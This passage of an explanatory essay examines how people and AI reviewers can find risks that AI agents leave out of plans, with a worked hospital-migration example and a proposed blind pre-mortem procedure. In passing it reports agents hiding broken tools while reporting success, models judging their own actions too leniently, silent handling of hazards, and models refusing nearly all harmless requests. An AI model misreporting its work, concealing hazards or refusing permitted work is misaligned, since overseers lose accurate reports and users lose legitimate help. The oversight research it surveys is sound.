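Approving a whole plan at the start would replace many requests with one, which should reduce fatigue, but oversight would then depend on a single reading of the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Participants in the study by He and colleagues judged only six plans, too few to cause much fatigue, and still trusted the flawed plans as much as the sound ones.

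### Ignorance, inattention or withholding

Of the three reasons a planner may leave out a risk, inattention has the strongest evidence for AI. Models that recognised almost every danger in general terms missed about a fifth of them in the details of a job, and a second look by the same model prevented many unsafe actions. Smyth and colleagues tested newer models by planting defects in the files and checking whether the agents reported them. When an agent had read every line needed to identify a defect, it still failed to report the defect about 17% of the time.

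The same experiment shows that an agent can miss a defect because it hasn't read the information available to it. When an agent had not read all the relevant lines in the folder, it reported the defect only 1.8% of the time. No experiment is needed to show that an agent can also lack facts that nobody wrote down, such as the pharmacy link. It could still ask about them, but the low scores for guessing in Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that it often wouldn't.

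No one has shown that AI planners deliberately leave risks out of their plans, but Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which agents hid obstacles such as broken tools and reported success.

An agent can also deal with a danger without mentioning it. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a set of tests in which agents use risky add-ons, has a separate category for agents that avoid the danger and finish the job without warning the user. The result is safe this time, but the user doesn't learn about the hazard and may run into it later. Suppose the hospital's agent had noticed the duplicate reminders and added a step to switch off the old system's messages, without explaining why. A manager trying to shorten the weekend's work could delete that step as unnecessary.

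## AI models as reviewers of AI plans

Human approvers miss so much in plans written by AI that it could help to have a model check those plans. The agent can review its own plan, a different model can review it, or a model can help people review it. At the hospital, no AI reviewer would find the pharmacy link by reading the same files as the agent, but a model that helped people talk through the plan might get a pharmacist to mention it.

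### Models that review their own work

In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models think about harm before answering a request. They prompted the model to list specific ways the request could lead to a harmful or incorrect answer, explain the consequences of each, set constraints to prevent them, and then answer within those constraints. They call this "premortem reasoning", but it lacks the prospective hindsight in Klein's procedure, because the model is asked what could go wrong rather than told that something has gone wrong. It does share one advantage with a blind first pass, because the model lists the harms before it has an answer to defend.

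One of their tests used 2,652 requests that a lawyer, doctor or financial adviser should refuse on ethical grounds. Three AI judges scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The averages below are for three small open-weight models.

| What the prompt contained | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 3.22 |
| The request and an instruction to reason step by step | 3.21 |
| The request and an instruction to be safe | 2.62 |
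| The request and the InvThink instructions | 2.19 |

Reasoning about harm made a difference, but more reasoning by itself did not. The researchers also trained the models on lists of harms written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaging 2.4 harms per request, and then used reinforcement learning. This lowered the scores to between 1.22 and 1.97. Longer lists did not always help. One of the larger models, with 32 billion parameters, did best with two to five lines of reasoning about harm and slightly worse with more.

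These results measure the models' final answers, not whether the models found omitted risks. The judges did not score the lists of harms, and the reinforcement learning reward depended only on the answer. A model could therefore list three irrelevant harms, miss the serious one and still receive the highest score for refusing.

Kim, Kim and colleagues also tested whether the lists had to be about harm. They rewrote 23,063 training examples to list positive goals instead, and the model trained on these was just as safe as the one trained on harms. However, both models refused 98% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, and a model that refuses nearly everything will look safe whatever it lists. A different model, trained with the reinforcement learning version of the method, still refused 36% of the harmless requests, or 32% after the researchers added a penalty for refusing them.

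*PreFlect* is closer to plan review, because its model criticises an agent's plan before the agent acts. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, first ran an agent three times on each of a set of practice tasks and kept the tasks on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A model compared the good and bad runs and described the planning mistakes that separated them. After merging and pruning these descriptions, the researchers had three types of error:

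- The plan doesn't check that an answer meets every condition of the task.
- The plan relies on a tool that is unsuited to the job.
- The plan accepts a source after only a shallow look at its content.

For each new task, the agent writes a plan, and a reviewing step compares it with this list and revises the plan. If the agent gets stuck later, it writes a new plan, which goes through the same review. In one task, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a defunct website. After 14 unsuccessful steps, it planned to fetch the site's banner image from a web archive. The review showed that the agent's page-reading tool couldn't retrieve images, so the agent read the archived page's source code instead and found the answer.

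Wang and colleagues tested the method on GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks that involve browsing and reading files. These are the results with GPT-4.1, now an old model:

| Version of the agent | Tasks solved, out of 165 |
|---|---|
| No review | 76 |
| Reflexion or Self-Refine, which review work after the agent has done it | 82 each |
| PreFlect without the list of errors | 83 |
| PreFlect without replanning | 85 |
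| Full PreFlect | 96 |

The gain was similar with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 83 tasks solved to 98. With GPT-4.1, the review added only about 18% to the cost. But removing either the error list or the replanning eliminates most of the improvement. The version without replanning is the best guide to what a single review before approval can do, and it solved nine more tasks than the agent with no review. Each task was attempted only once, so chance could account for some of that difference.

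PreFlect doesn't measure omitted risks either. The reviewing step flagged 74% of the plans as risky, and nobody checked how many of the flags were valid. The agent solved 46% of the tasks without review, so some of the flagged plans might have worked, although the two percentages aren't directly comparable because a hard task could contribute several plans. Two of the three error types made up 98% of the flags. Those may be the agent's main weaknesses, but a reviewer given a list of three errors will mostly find those three, much as people judging a pruned fault tree attributed failures to the branches they could see. A check that the plan meets every stated condition would pass the hospital's plan, because nobody stated that the pharmacy must keep receiving appointments.

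A model may also review its own work too leniently. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated an action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own than when the same action had a neutral label. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated and weaker for actions from people or other models. A developer who tests a reviewing model on a fixed set of other people's plans may therefore overestimate how strictly it will review its own. Hiding the author's name may not remove the bias, because the models seemed to recognise their own answers.

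Self-review can still help. When Tang and colleagues used the same model as a separate verifier, agents acted safely much more often. A lenient reviewer can catch lapses of attention, but its approval is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

### Measuring how alike two models are

Using a different model as the reviewer should reduce this leniency, but it helps less with omitted risks if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. To find out whether they do, researchers can't simply count how often two models agree, because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. An older measure called *error consistency* corrects for this. If a1 and a2 are the shares of questions that each model gets right, then:

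expected agreement = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2)

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

"Agreement" here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and they are both wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. When the two models are equally accurate, this similarity equals the correlation in the joint-miss formula.

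In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for the models' real accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the small Qwen model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41%, against 51% for the Llama model).

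Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, replacing both planner and reviewer with better models would reduce the number of mistakes each makes but increase the share they have in common. The researchers had to rely on multiple-choice questions to measure similarity, and they showed that it correlates with the favouritism, not that it causes it.

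Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models in pairs, using only the questions both models got wrong. On one public leaderboard, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice understates how much agreement to expect, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models look wrong together. But these effects can't explain why some pairs agreed much more often than others. Sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8 on the leaderboard that recorded architectures. Accurate models made more similar errors even when they shared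 neither a developer nor an architecture.

These researchers also found why judges overrate related models. A judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. By the same reasoning, an AI reviewer will accept a plan that omits the rollback deadline if it would have omitted the deadline too.

### What a panel adds

An approver might hope to solve this with a panel of AI reviewers. Researchers have recently begun to report how many independent judges a panel is worth, using the formula:

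effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Here n is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

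Adding judges soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / c. With a correlation of 0.36, it stays below 2.8 however many judges vote. But reviewers who look for omitted risks can pool their lists instead of voting. Another reviewer then removes nothing from the list, but may add false alarms as well as valid risks. The panel is still limited by the share of risks that every member misses, like the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong.

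*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges that check labels for online shopping, provides the most useful figures for a reviewer from the same developer as the proposer. The errors of two judges from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for two judges from different families. Suppose these correlations also held for the plan with 100 risks, of which the proposer and the reviewer each find 70. By the joint-miss formula, both would miss about 20 risks if they belonged to the same family, 16 if they belonged to different families and 9 if their errors were independent. On these figures, choosing another developer's model is worthwhile, but it reduces the number of risks both miss by only about a third as much as independence would.

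Nobody knows whether AI models' errors are more or less correlated on plan risks than on shopping labels or exam questions. The correlation may be higher when the planner and reviewer read the same documents, since neither can report what those documents leave out, and lower when the reviewer gets a different task, such as following one patient through a weekend under the plan.

Models with different designs can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On one decision model's most confident wrong verdicts, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Larger models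 from the same companies repeated the errors too. These were current models, whereas the two big studies of model similarity used models that are now old. Some of the shared "errors" may be due to the labels, since human raters can follow conventions that aren't in the instructions.

An approver who consults only the panel can't detect errors that all its members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for judges who give scores. Suppose a plan deserves 6 out of 10 and every judge overrates it by 2 points. The scores, and the amount of disagreement among them, look exactly as they would if accurate judges had scored a plan worth 8. To tell the two cases apart, the approver needs information from outside the panel, such as from a test, an event or a person who knows the pharmacy.

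Their work is also relevant to agents that write many plans and submit the one an AI panel likes best. These agents tend to pick plans whose faults the panel overlooks. Under the assumptions of their proof, the upper limit on the expected overrating grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans. Going from 10 plans to 100 therefore raises the part of the limit that depends on the number of plans by about 40%. Drexler's scheme, in which critics choose among competing proposals, would have the same weakness if the critics all missed the same kinds of faults.

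### False alarms from AI reviewers

AI reviewers can do damage by objecting too much as well as too little. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a model that watched for signs that an agent was about to fail and intervened when it saw them. Given one run that failed and one that succeeded, the model would rate the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet its interventions cut one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed another's.

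This happens because interventions rescue some runs that would have failed and disrupt some that would have succeeded. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 runs would fail, and a critic flags 18 of those and 12 of the 80 good ones. If intervening rescues a fifth of the flagged bad runs and ruins half of the flagged good ones, it saves about 4 runs and loses 6. If 60 of the 100 runs would fail, the same critic would flag 54 bad runs and 6 good ones, and intervening would save about 11 and lose 3. Vasudev and colleagues found that intervention had no effect or did harm on tasks where agents usually succeeded, and raised success by 2.8 points on a benchmark where agents usually failed. They recommend a pilot on 50 tasks before switching a critic on.

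*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) found much less harm. The researchers simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents issued refunds, recalled products and recorded damaged stock. A supervising model saw each irreversible action before the agent took it and could replace one action per run. The researchers then continued the run five times from the replacement and five times from the agent's original action, and compared the results. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, and the supervisors did not know which.

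| Supervisor | Failing runs it interrupted, of 62 | Rise in success on failing runs | Good runs it interrupted, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 points | 3 |

Interrupting the good runs did almost no harm here, because in most cases the supervisor issued a refund or sent an email in place of the agent's, and the agent then finished the job. Interruptions may do more harm in other environments.

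The supervisors might also be less reliable in everyday use than the table suggests, because 71% of the runs in the experiment were bad. If only 10 runs in 100 were bad and the rates stayed the same, GPT-6 Luna would interrupt all 10 bad runs and about 29 good ones, so three-quarters of its interruptions would be false alarms. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the share would be about a quarter. Both estimates are rough because the experiment included only 25 good runs.

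Four of the supervisors also took a second test, in which they saw the complete record of a failed run, were told that it had failed, and proposed one correction. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45 points in this test, compared with 31 in live supervision. The other three showed no clear difference between the two. During live runs, GPT-6.1 Sol often stepped in too early and made the agent read another document, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. Its better result in the second test does not clearly support the pre-mortem, because it knew that the run had failed but also had the complete record, which does not exist yet when a pre-mortem is held.

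A false alarm about a plan usually does less harm than one in the middle of a run, because nothing is running yet that could break. Somebody still has to spend time checking it, and the planner may change something that was fine. In the study by He and colleagues, people who edited sound plans made them slightly worse, and an agent that accepts every objection from a reviewing model could do the same.

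### Models that help people review

In the third arrangement, people find the risks and a model improves their discussion. The best evidence comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 414 people in 138 groups of three. It used a hidden profile, like the study in which students chose an airline pilot. Each group used online chat to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. All three members saw the same four attributes of each candidate, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The experiment divided the information so that each member's share pointed to a different candidate.

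Two-thirds of the groups had help from GPT-5. After each new message, the system scored how useful three possible interventions would be, and made the highest-scoring one if it passed a threshold:

- It summarised the discussion.
- It prompted a member who had said little.
- It played devil's advocate for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

The model sent messages to everyone in half of the assisted groups and privately to individual members in the other half. It never received the candidates' ratings, so it could not have determined the right answer.

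Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) got the right answer. With help, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, whether the messages were private or public. Groups that received public messages also brought out more of the best candidate's privately held attributes, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7.

This is encouraging for uncovering facts that aren't in any file. A model that knows nothing about the pharmacy could still notice that the pharmacist hasn't spoken and ask for their view, but only if someone has invited the pharmacist.

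But the experiment can't show which intervention helped. Every assisted group used the same system, which included all three interventions. Nearly everyone received a summary, and most people also saw the devil's advocate. The summaries might account for the entire rise from 32.6% to 56.5%, so it doesn't show that AI devil's advocacy helped.

A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Assisted groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, and they sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement. Some of their gain may therefore have come from persuading the last doubter, which is useful in a hiring decision but isn't the same as uncovering new facts.

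Córdova and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, AI facilitators increased information sharing but did not reliably improve decisions. In their own study, the groups were made up of strangers who met once, and no group had a trained human facilitator for comparison. Group members also started out leaning towards different candidates. Groups that agree from the start are harder to facilitate, and are probably more common when people approve a plan.

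### When the dissenter is junior

People who know about a risk may keep quiet because someone senior likes the plan. Two experiments by a team in South Korea tested whether a model could help. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), 48 people worked in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus, and the instructions gave the junior a reason to prefer a different option. The groups made one decision on their own and another with a model that posted a counterargument after every eight messages.

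With the model, satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, and among juniors from 4.1 to 5.0. People's sense that it was safe to speak up and the mental effort they reported hardly changed. The researchers did not measure the quality of the decisions. The satisfaction result is still relevant because structured conflict lowered satisfaction in the older management experiments.

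The team's later study, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), had 96 participants in 24 groups. This time, juniors could also send their objections privately to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. It mixed these with counterarguments it had generated itself, so the seniors couldn't tell whether anyone in the group disagreed.

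The model's own counterarguments again improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. Juniors participated more when the model relayed their messages, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. The researchers had expected the disguise to protect them. Perhaps the juniors disliked watching others dismiss their arguments because they thought a machine wrote them, when defending those arguments would have revealed who did.

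The disguise has another drawback for a reviewer looking for omitted risks, because it hides how the person objecting knows about the problem. "Nobody will use the new system until Monday" is a strong objection from the receptionist who works those shifts, but it sounds like a guess as an unsigned remark from a chat program. A safer design might relay the objection as a colleague's and withhold only the name, though people in a small group may easily work out who it was.

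### Does a model's objection count as sincere?

Nemeth's experiments suggest that people benefit less from an objection if they know that someone assigned it. An approver can ask whether a model would have approved a different plan, which is simpler than the philosophical question of whether a model can hold a view sincerely. As with a human critic, the mere fact that a model objects is evidence only if it objects selectively. In the shop simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 interrupted 61 of 62 failing runs and 1 of 25 good ones, so an interruption from it was strong evidence that a run was failing.

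All three group experiments used assigned dissent. The Korean model posted its counterarguments on a schedule, regardless of how sound the group's reasoning was. The hiring model objected when people agreed quickly, but it didn't have the candidates' ratings and so had no basis for judging the agreement wrong. An objection from either model was therefore not evidence of a mistake, though it might have prompted someone to think again.

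Nemeth thinks sincere dissenters are effective partly because they show courage. A model has no job or friendships to risk, so its objections may be less effective than a person's. But nobody has to resent a colleague for the criticism, which may be why people in the Korean experiments were more satisfied with it when it came from an AI.

No experiment appears to have separated these effects. One could repeat Nemeth's design, giving every group the same scripted objections. Some groups would believe that a colleague disagreed with them, others that a model had reviewed the plan and found fault with it, and others that a model had been instructed to object. To be useful for plan review, the experiment would use a plan with known omissions and count how many each group then found.

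## A review procedure for AI-generated plans

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for finding the risks that an AI agent leaves out of a plan. The studies of pre-mortems, dissent and red teams suggest an eight-step procedure, though much of it goes beyond what they tested.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose plans for full review by their stakes and reversibility | Extrapolated. Official guidance recommends it, but no trial compares it with other ways of choosing. |
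| 2. Show reviewers the goal, actions and resources, but not the declared risks | Extrapolated from experiments on fault trees and on thinking up options. |
| 3. Each reviewer writes a pre-mortem alone | Partly supported. Pre-mortem teams found more quality risks in the torpedo experiment, which tested the whole procedure as a bundle. |
| 4. Reviewers go through a list of hazard categories | Partly supported. People underrate causes they can't see on a list, and guided reviews at Savannah River added to what pre-mortems had found. |
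| 5. Compare the reviewers' list with the declared one | Extrapolated from software inspection. |
| 6. The planner answers each new risk in writing | Extrapolated from cases in which nobody had to answer a warning. |
| 7. Mitigate, test or accept each risk, or reject it with a reason | Extrapolated. |
| 8. Someone other than the planner decides | Partly supported. Models judge their own actions too leniently. |

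### Choosing the plan and briefing the reviewers

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos sorts requests to its IT support agent by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

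The hospital's migration affects live patient records, so a mistake could do serious harm. It looks reversible because the plan includes a way back to the old system, but only a review would reveal that this option ends before anyone can use it. Whoever sorts the plans should therefore judge them by what they affect, not by how easy the planner says they are to undo. General Wilson's 1975 conditions likewise reserved review for judgments that could do great harm.

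The hospital manager picks a ward nurse, a receptionist, a pharmacist and a database engineer, and adds an AI model from a different developer to reduce correlated errors. The manager gives these reviewers the goal, the timetable, each action, and the systems, accounts and staff involved, but holds back the six declared risks and their countermeasures. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that overseers record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation, and note that this also leaves a record for later audits.

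The reviewers should also see which files the agent opened and what it looked for but didn't find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that agent interfaces need to help people review such gaps. If the agent searched for a diagram of connected systems and found none, the reviewers know to ask about those systems.

### Making the separate list

The manager asks the reviewers to imagine that it is three weeks later and the hospital has gone back to using paper. They spend ten minutes silently writing down possible reasons, then five more doing the same for a migration that only annoyed everyone. The manager collects their answers before any discussion.

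The pharmacist writes that the pharmacy received no appointments on Monday. In the milder round, the receptionist writes that patients got every reminder twice. The manager discovers the rollback problem by reading the engineer's note about Sunday evening alongside the receptionist's about Monday morning. The manager has also asked the AI model to follow one patient through the weekend, and it finds a risk that nobody else has thought of. Patients can book online on Saturday, after the agent has copied the old system's records, and those bookings would disappear.

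The manager takes the hazard categories from *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), which lists nine kinds of hazard, including damage to data, misuse of access rights and harm to users. It also lists three kinds of failure: the agent itself goes wrong, someone manipulates it, or a tool or resource breaks. Reviewers combine a part of the system, a kind of failure and a hazard, and ask whether the combination makes sense. Under "Data", the engineer finds that the plan never deletes a temporary copy of every patient's record, and under "Identity and access management", that the agent's administrator account stays open after the weekend.

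Some categories, such as hateful content, are irrelevant here. The list covers the hazards of AI agents, so the manager adds questions about the hospital: which departments use this data, after which deadlines an option is no longer available, and who is on duty. Khoo and colleagues suggest that organisations keep only risks supported by research or industry cases. That may suit a permanent register, but it is a bad rule for reviewing a single plan because it could exclude the risk from the pharmacy link, which exists only at this hospital.

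### Comparing the lists and answering the new risks

The reviewers have 13 different risks, which the manager compares with the agent's six. Under a rule set in advance, two entries match if the same countermeasure would deal with both. Four match (the overrun, the corrupted records, the login problems and the slow system), which leaves nine for the agent to answer. The reviewers missed the agent's other two risks, the old entries that don't fit the new format and the extra training, and both are real.

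Each answer has to cite a file, a test or a person who could confirm it. The agent replies that no file it read mentions a link to the pharmacy. This is true, but a link could still exist, so the manager phones the pharmacy. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking human overseers "what evidence would change your mind?", which is a good question for the planner too.

Six of the nine are valid, and three turn out to be false alarms. For example, the nurse feared that the new system couldn't print wristband labels, but a test shows that it can.

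| New risk | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy stops receiving appointments | Tests a new connection with trial appointments before the move |
| The way back closes on Sunday evening | Keeps the old system ready to restore until Wednesday |
| Patients get two reminders | Switches off the old system's messages and writes the reason in the plan |
| Weekend online bookings disappear | Closes online booking from Friday evening to Monday morning |
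| A temporary copy of the records remains | Encrypts the copy and deletes it on Wednesday |
| The agent's administrator account stays open | Accepts this until Wednesday, because the agent may have to restore the old system |

The pharmacy test takes several days, so the migration moves to the following weekend. Keeping the old system until Wednesday creates a new risk. If the hospital returns to the old system on Tuesday, it will lose every booking staff have made in the new one since Monday. The receptionists will therefore save a list of new bookings each evening. Because changes like this can create new risks, reviewers have reason to look again at the altered parts of a plan.

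The hospital's operations director makes the decision because the project manager has promised a date and would benefit from approval, a conflict of interest that Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to avoid. The director reads the agent's answers in full and writes a short reason for the decision, as IMDA suggests for high-risk actions.

The director approves only this version of the plan. Somebody at the hospital has to compare the weekend's log with the plan, because people may assume that an agent followed its plan, as developers did in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The agent also has to stop and ask before taking a step that isn't in the plan.

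### What the estimate of 15 means

The agent declared 6 valid risks, the reviewers found 10, and 4 are on both lists, so the director knows of 12. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is 6 × 10 / 4 = 15, so about three may be on neither list.

The director can safely conclude that the agent listed no more than half of the plan's risks, and that there are probably more to find. Another search is worthwhile, preferably by someone with different knowledge, such as a person who books patient transport.

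The director should treat "three" as a rough estimate. If the manager had matched one more pair of risks, the estimate would be 12 risks in total with 1 unseen, and with one pair fewer it would be 20 with 7 unseen. The director also can't tell from the estimate how serious the unseen risks are, or whether the agent withheld anything.

The true number is also likely to be higher, because both lists tend to miss the same things. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides data for checking the formula against a known total. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a separate model checks its actions. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for permission. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, the automated check blocked 937, and both caught 137. The formula gives a total of 937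 × 143 / 137 = 978, which implies that both missed 35. They actually missed 110, although the correlation between their misses was only about 0.09.

The most useful response to unseen risks may be a precaution that doesn't depend on knowing what they are. Keeping the old system ready until Wednesday protects the hospital against many faults that nobody has listed. Moving one small clinic first would do the same.

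### How current products and guidance handle approval

Most coding agents with a planning mode show the plan and wait for the user to respond. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that Claude Code's users can approve the plan, edit it or send it back with comments. The separate model that reviews actions in auto mode doesn't assess the plan as a whole. xAI's agent shows users the plan even if it is empty or they have turned on automatic approval for other actions. In Antigravity, Google's development tool, people can comment on a plan while the agent keeps working, so a comment could arrive after the step it concerns.

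Users seem to engage with plans. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Users may reject many of these plans because they prefer a different design, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they find omitted risks.

*How to Approve AI Coding Plans Before Execution*, a guide from the open-source review tool Plannotator, advises users to approve a plan only if it states its risks, among other things, well enough for the agent to proceed. The hospital's original plan might have met this standard. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes that an agent check a plan for ambiguities before carrying it out, and ask the user about any important choice that remains open. That could reduce the guesses an agent makes without telling the user, but only where the agent notices that it is guessing.

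The closest product to an independent risk review is a critic in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* explains that a model from a different family reads the plan before work starts and sorts its objections into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions. GitHub calls the critic an "independent reviewer", which is fair as a description of the model choice, but the critic starts from the finished plan. The planning agent also normally decides whether to consult the critic and what to do with its objections, and gives the user only a summary of them. Users can request a critique themselves, but they could probably get more from it by giving a second model only the goal and the actions, asking for risks, and reading the full answer.

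Official guidance covers who should give approval in more detail than how approvers should look for risks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a person as well when they are high. It also recommends having a second agent check new tasks against policy. But several agents may miss the same risk, and a policy is unlikely to mention the hospital's pharmacy link.

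IMDA wants human approval for irreversible actions, and suggests that editing a plan may be more productive than accepting or rejecting it. It also advises including the associated risk or a confidence score in the approval request. This helps a busy approver, but it shows them the system's assessment before they have made their own. None of these products or guidelines appears to include a stage at which reviewers list risks without seeing the planner's list.

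### Objections about cost, scale and ritual

Reviewers can find risks the planner missed even if they know less than the planner, as long as they know different things. They also read the planner's list of risks after making their own. This argument is weaker for highly technical plans, such as a change to a large program that no person has read in full. People can still ask who would be affected if the change failed, but another model may have to look for faults in the code.

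The number of plans is a harder problem. A review that takes four people an hour and a half uses six hours of staff time. If an organisation's agents write 200 plans a day and it fully reviews the riskiest 10%, it needs 120 hours a day, or 15 people doing nothing else. Full review is practical only for a small number of plans. Reviewers can examine a type of plan once and reuse the result until something relevant changes. For plans with moderate stakes, one person could spend ten minutes on a blind list while a second model makes another. It also makes sense to review a random sample of the remaining plans, because otherwise nobody will learn whether the sorting is wrong.

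Automated checks can free people for this work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing agent for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In an illustration of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's permission. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer route for 4 of those 7, which left 3 for the user. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while people stopped 13.6%. The rate for people fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is better evidence of approval fatigue than users' own reports.

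Both companies sell the products they tested, and Anthropic's testers were not protecting their own systems. The danger was also visible in the command, whereas a command to switch off the hospital's old system looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the pharmacy. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent.

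An approver can miss the most serious risk in a long list. Twelve risks are manageable, but the pre-mortems at Savannah River produced 32 on average. GitHub's "blocking" label is a good way to sort them, since the approver can start with the risks that must be fixed before work begins. Voting is riskier, because the pharmacist might be the only person to vote for the pharmacy link. Each reviewer could instead put one risk at the top of the list, whatever the others think.

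Under this procedure an objection only requires an answer, so a false alarm need not block a good plan. If a telephone call takes 10 minutes and a failed pharmacy link would take up 500 hours of staff time, the call is worth making when the chance of a problem is more than 1 in 3,000. The threshold is much higher for a more disruptive response, such as a week's delay. Canale and Soulis told their AI supervisors that needless interventions and missed mistakes would both count against them. An organisation could give its reviewers the same instruction, but if it punishes false alarms heavily, it will probably hear about fewer real risks.

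The most persistent danger is that reviewers go through the procedure without really checking the plan. Asking them whether they are paying attention won't help much, because they may not notice a lapse until later. In preliminary research by Dissanayake and colleagues, 12 people accepted plausible work from AI without a thorough check and recognised this only afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. A blind review provides a similar test because the planner's declared risks are hidden from reviewers and can be compared with the risks they find. Reviewers who usually find four out of six declared risks are evidently looking, but if they start finding none, they may have stopped checking carefully.

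IMDA also suggests tracking how long people take to review an agent's actions and how often they reject or modify them. A low rejection rate may mean that people approve automatically or that the plans are good. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measures amount to surveillance of staff and that people may start working to the measure. They also warn that if developers use approvals to train agents, the agents may learn to write plans that are easy to skim. An organisation could reduce this danger by auditing approvals before anyone uses them for training. If a year of reviews has never changed a certain type of plan, it is reasonable to stop reviewing that type in full.

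### A trial of the procedure

A trial could use AI-written plans from finished projects, with some known valid risks removed from their declared lists. Reviewers should be able to infer some of the removed risks, like the duplicate reminders, from the documents. Other removed risks, like the pharmacy link, should require local knowledge, so the trial would need to recruit reviewers who do that kind of work. Some plans should keep their complete lists, to show how many false alarms each method produces when nothing is missing.

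*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) is a partial model for the proposed trial. The researchers planted errors in AI-written plans for five office tasks, and in one task the error was a missing step. Participants saw the same plans, and the researchers compared prompts meant to make them think harder. The proposed trial would remove risks from the declared list instead of planting errors in the plan's steps.

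The researchers would randomly assign teams of four to one of three methods:

- *List-checking:* the team receives the full plan and assesses the declared risks.
- *Blind pre-mortem:* the team follows steps 2 to 5 of the procedure.
- *Red team:* the team receives the full plan, reviews its assumptions and may question the project's staff.

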